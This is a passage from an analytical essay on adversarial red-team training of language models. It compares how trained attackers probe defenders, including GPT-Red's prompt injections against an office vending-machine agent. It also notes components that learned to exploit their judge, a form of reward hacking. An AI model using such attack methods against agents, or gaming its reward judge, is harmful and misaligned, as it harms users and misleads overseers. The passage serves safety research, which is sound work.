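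When Wen and colleagues removed the attacker and trained the defender only on plain harmful requests, disguised ones succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent under the full method. But that defender answered only 49.6 per cent of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 96.8 per cent under the full method. Freezing the attacker after its initial training also let 12.7 per cent of disguised requests succeed, and that defender answered 91.6 per cent of the look-alikes. Here, training the two against each other made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but no harder to break. The designer wants that ability too, but a defender can be perfectly safe without it.

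In AdvGame, by contrast, freezing the attacker raised the success rate of disguised requests from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent. The results may differ because MAGIC's attacker had already been trained on twenty ways of rewriting a request before it was frozen, while AdvGame's had learned only the required format.

Details outside the game's description affected the defender's safety more than freezing the attacker did. AdvGame's judge compares two replies and picks the better one. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each reply separately, both components seemed to do better in training, but disguised requests succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time. The components had probably learned to exploit the judge, so the theorem's assumption that the reward model is right can fail without any sign in the training scores. In another test, the success rate of disguised requests rose to 49.5 per cent when the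 researchers stopped using a running average of recent weights to generate the training examples. The players and their objectives hadn't changed, so the objectives alone don't determine how safe the defender becomes.

It is also unclear how much of AdvGame's performance comes from dropping the zero-sum form. The version closest to Self-RedTeam, which scores replies separately and uses a similar learning algorithm, let through 22.3 per cent of disguised requests, compared with 41.1 per cent for Self-RedTeam. But its attacker has a different objective from Self-RedTeam's, and its components have separate weights.

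A pair trained like this reduces the failures that its attacker can find and its judge can recognise, and it remains useful if the judge also penalises needless refusals. This description is narrower than safety on every prompt, and it predicts the weak protection against unreadable attacks, which the equilibrium theorem would not.

### One defender or many

Once an attacker finds a trick that works, training does little to push it towards others until the defender learns to resist that trick. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another against a defender that kept learning. A single tactic made up 86.3 per cent of the first attacker's prompts, while no tactic exceeded 30 per cent of the second's. The second attacker's prompts also scored 17.8 per cent higher on a measure of how much their meanings differ.

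*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used the same idea at a far larger scale. GPT-Red is an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI trained it from its own model GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of its recent products took. The defenders earn their reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task, so they can't win by refusing to work.

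In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse, settling on a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was learning too. Liu and colleagues didn't see this, possibly because their runs lasted only 200 steps. OpenAI solved the problem by training the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick worked on all of them. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues don't quantify the gain in diversity, so the comparison between one defender and many rests mainly on their description.

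The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training as defenders learned to resist each new strategy. Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved defenders to see whether old attacks were just returning once the defender no longer resisted them. Later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly all the defenders, old and new, so the attacker was accumulating skill.

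OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On types of attack and task that the developers had kept out of its training, GPT-5.6's robustness rose above 50 per cent and in one case reached 89 per cent. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in a held-out exercise, it succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. On one difficult class of attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, which had robustness training but no attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The two models differ in many other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain the whole difference. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for several of these tests, so the results with human attackers are a useful check. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success. But people wrote those attacks for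 older models, and they might do better if they could study GPT-5.6.

### One network in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, one network with a single set of weights plays both attacker and defender. An instruction at the start assigns its role, and the network reasons in private before producing the attacker's prompt or the defender's reply. The components are therefore two ways of using one network, each with its own objective.

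Training a single set of weights on opposite objectives can make the gradients cancel. In the *xy* game, for example, if a developer forced *x* and *y* to be the same number, the two gradients would cancel completely and that number would never change. A large network can behave differently under different instructions, so its gradients cancel only partially. Wen and colleagues nonetheless use separate networks to avoid such conflicts. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the training signals for the two roles separately.

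Paulus and colleagues make the more basic objection that a model which can write harmful attacks when prompted to is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This slightly overstates the problem, because the model could reliably refuse when given the defender's instruction and still attack when given the attacker's. The equilibrium theorem covers only its behavior under the defender's instruction. But the objection is right about a released model whose users control the instructions, because anyone who can write the attacker's instruction can put the model in that role.

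Of the four meanings of "the system's goal", a component's objective fits this case best, provided the objective is assigned to a role rather than to the network. The network is disposed to attack under one instruction and to resist attacks under another. A developer who attributes the goal of safety to the weights will predict the network's behavior correctly only while it has the defender's instruction.

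### The attacker that is left over

Using separate networks for the attacker and defender removes this ambiguity, but the developer then has two trained models. AdvGame's attacker, allowed ten attempts per request, got a harmful reply from the original Qwen model 55.6 per cent of the time, a rate comparable to that of established attack methods. It succeeded 11.3 per cent of the time against the defender it was trained with. Paulus and colleagues present the attacker as a reusable tool for testing other models and recommend keeping it in controlled settings.

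GPT-Red is a stronger case. Wallace and colleagues had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. They gave it a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals, including cancelling another customer's order. It achieved all three against the real system. It also outperformed human testers on scenarios from the 2025 competition. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red* (2026), a news summary, gives the success rates as 84 per cent for GPT-Red and 13 per cent for the human testers. Some of that advantage comes from being able to try attacks on the target before submitting one, since GPT-5.5 without this ability did about as well as the human testers.

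OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the purpose of this training is to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wider deployment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes the attacker as an internal system. For such an attacker, the relevant meaning of "goal" is the disposition of the part that remains after training, which is contrary to the designer's purpose of making models safer. The same pipeline also produces a defender with the opposite disposition, so the system as a whole has no single disposition. Of the four meanings of "goal", only the designer's purpose covers both the attacker and the defender, but it doesn't predict what the attacker would do if someone else used it.

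GPT-Red's disposition may be less hostile than its record suggests. OpenAI also trained it on honesty and following instructions, and gave no reward for attacks that broke the rules of an exercise. It may therefore attack only when asked. A developer could test this by giving it an ordinary programming job that involves an easily manipulated agent, without mentioning attacks. If GPT-Red does the job and leaves the agent alone, its skill at attacking is a capability it uses on request. That would make it safer to keep inside OpenAI, but would not protect against someone who stole the weights and asked it to attack another company's systems.
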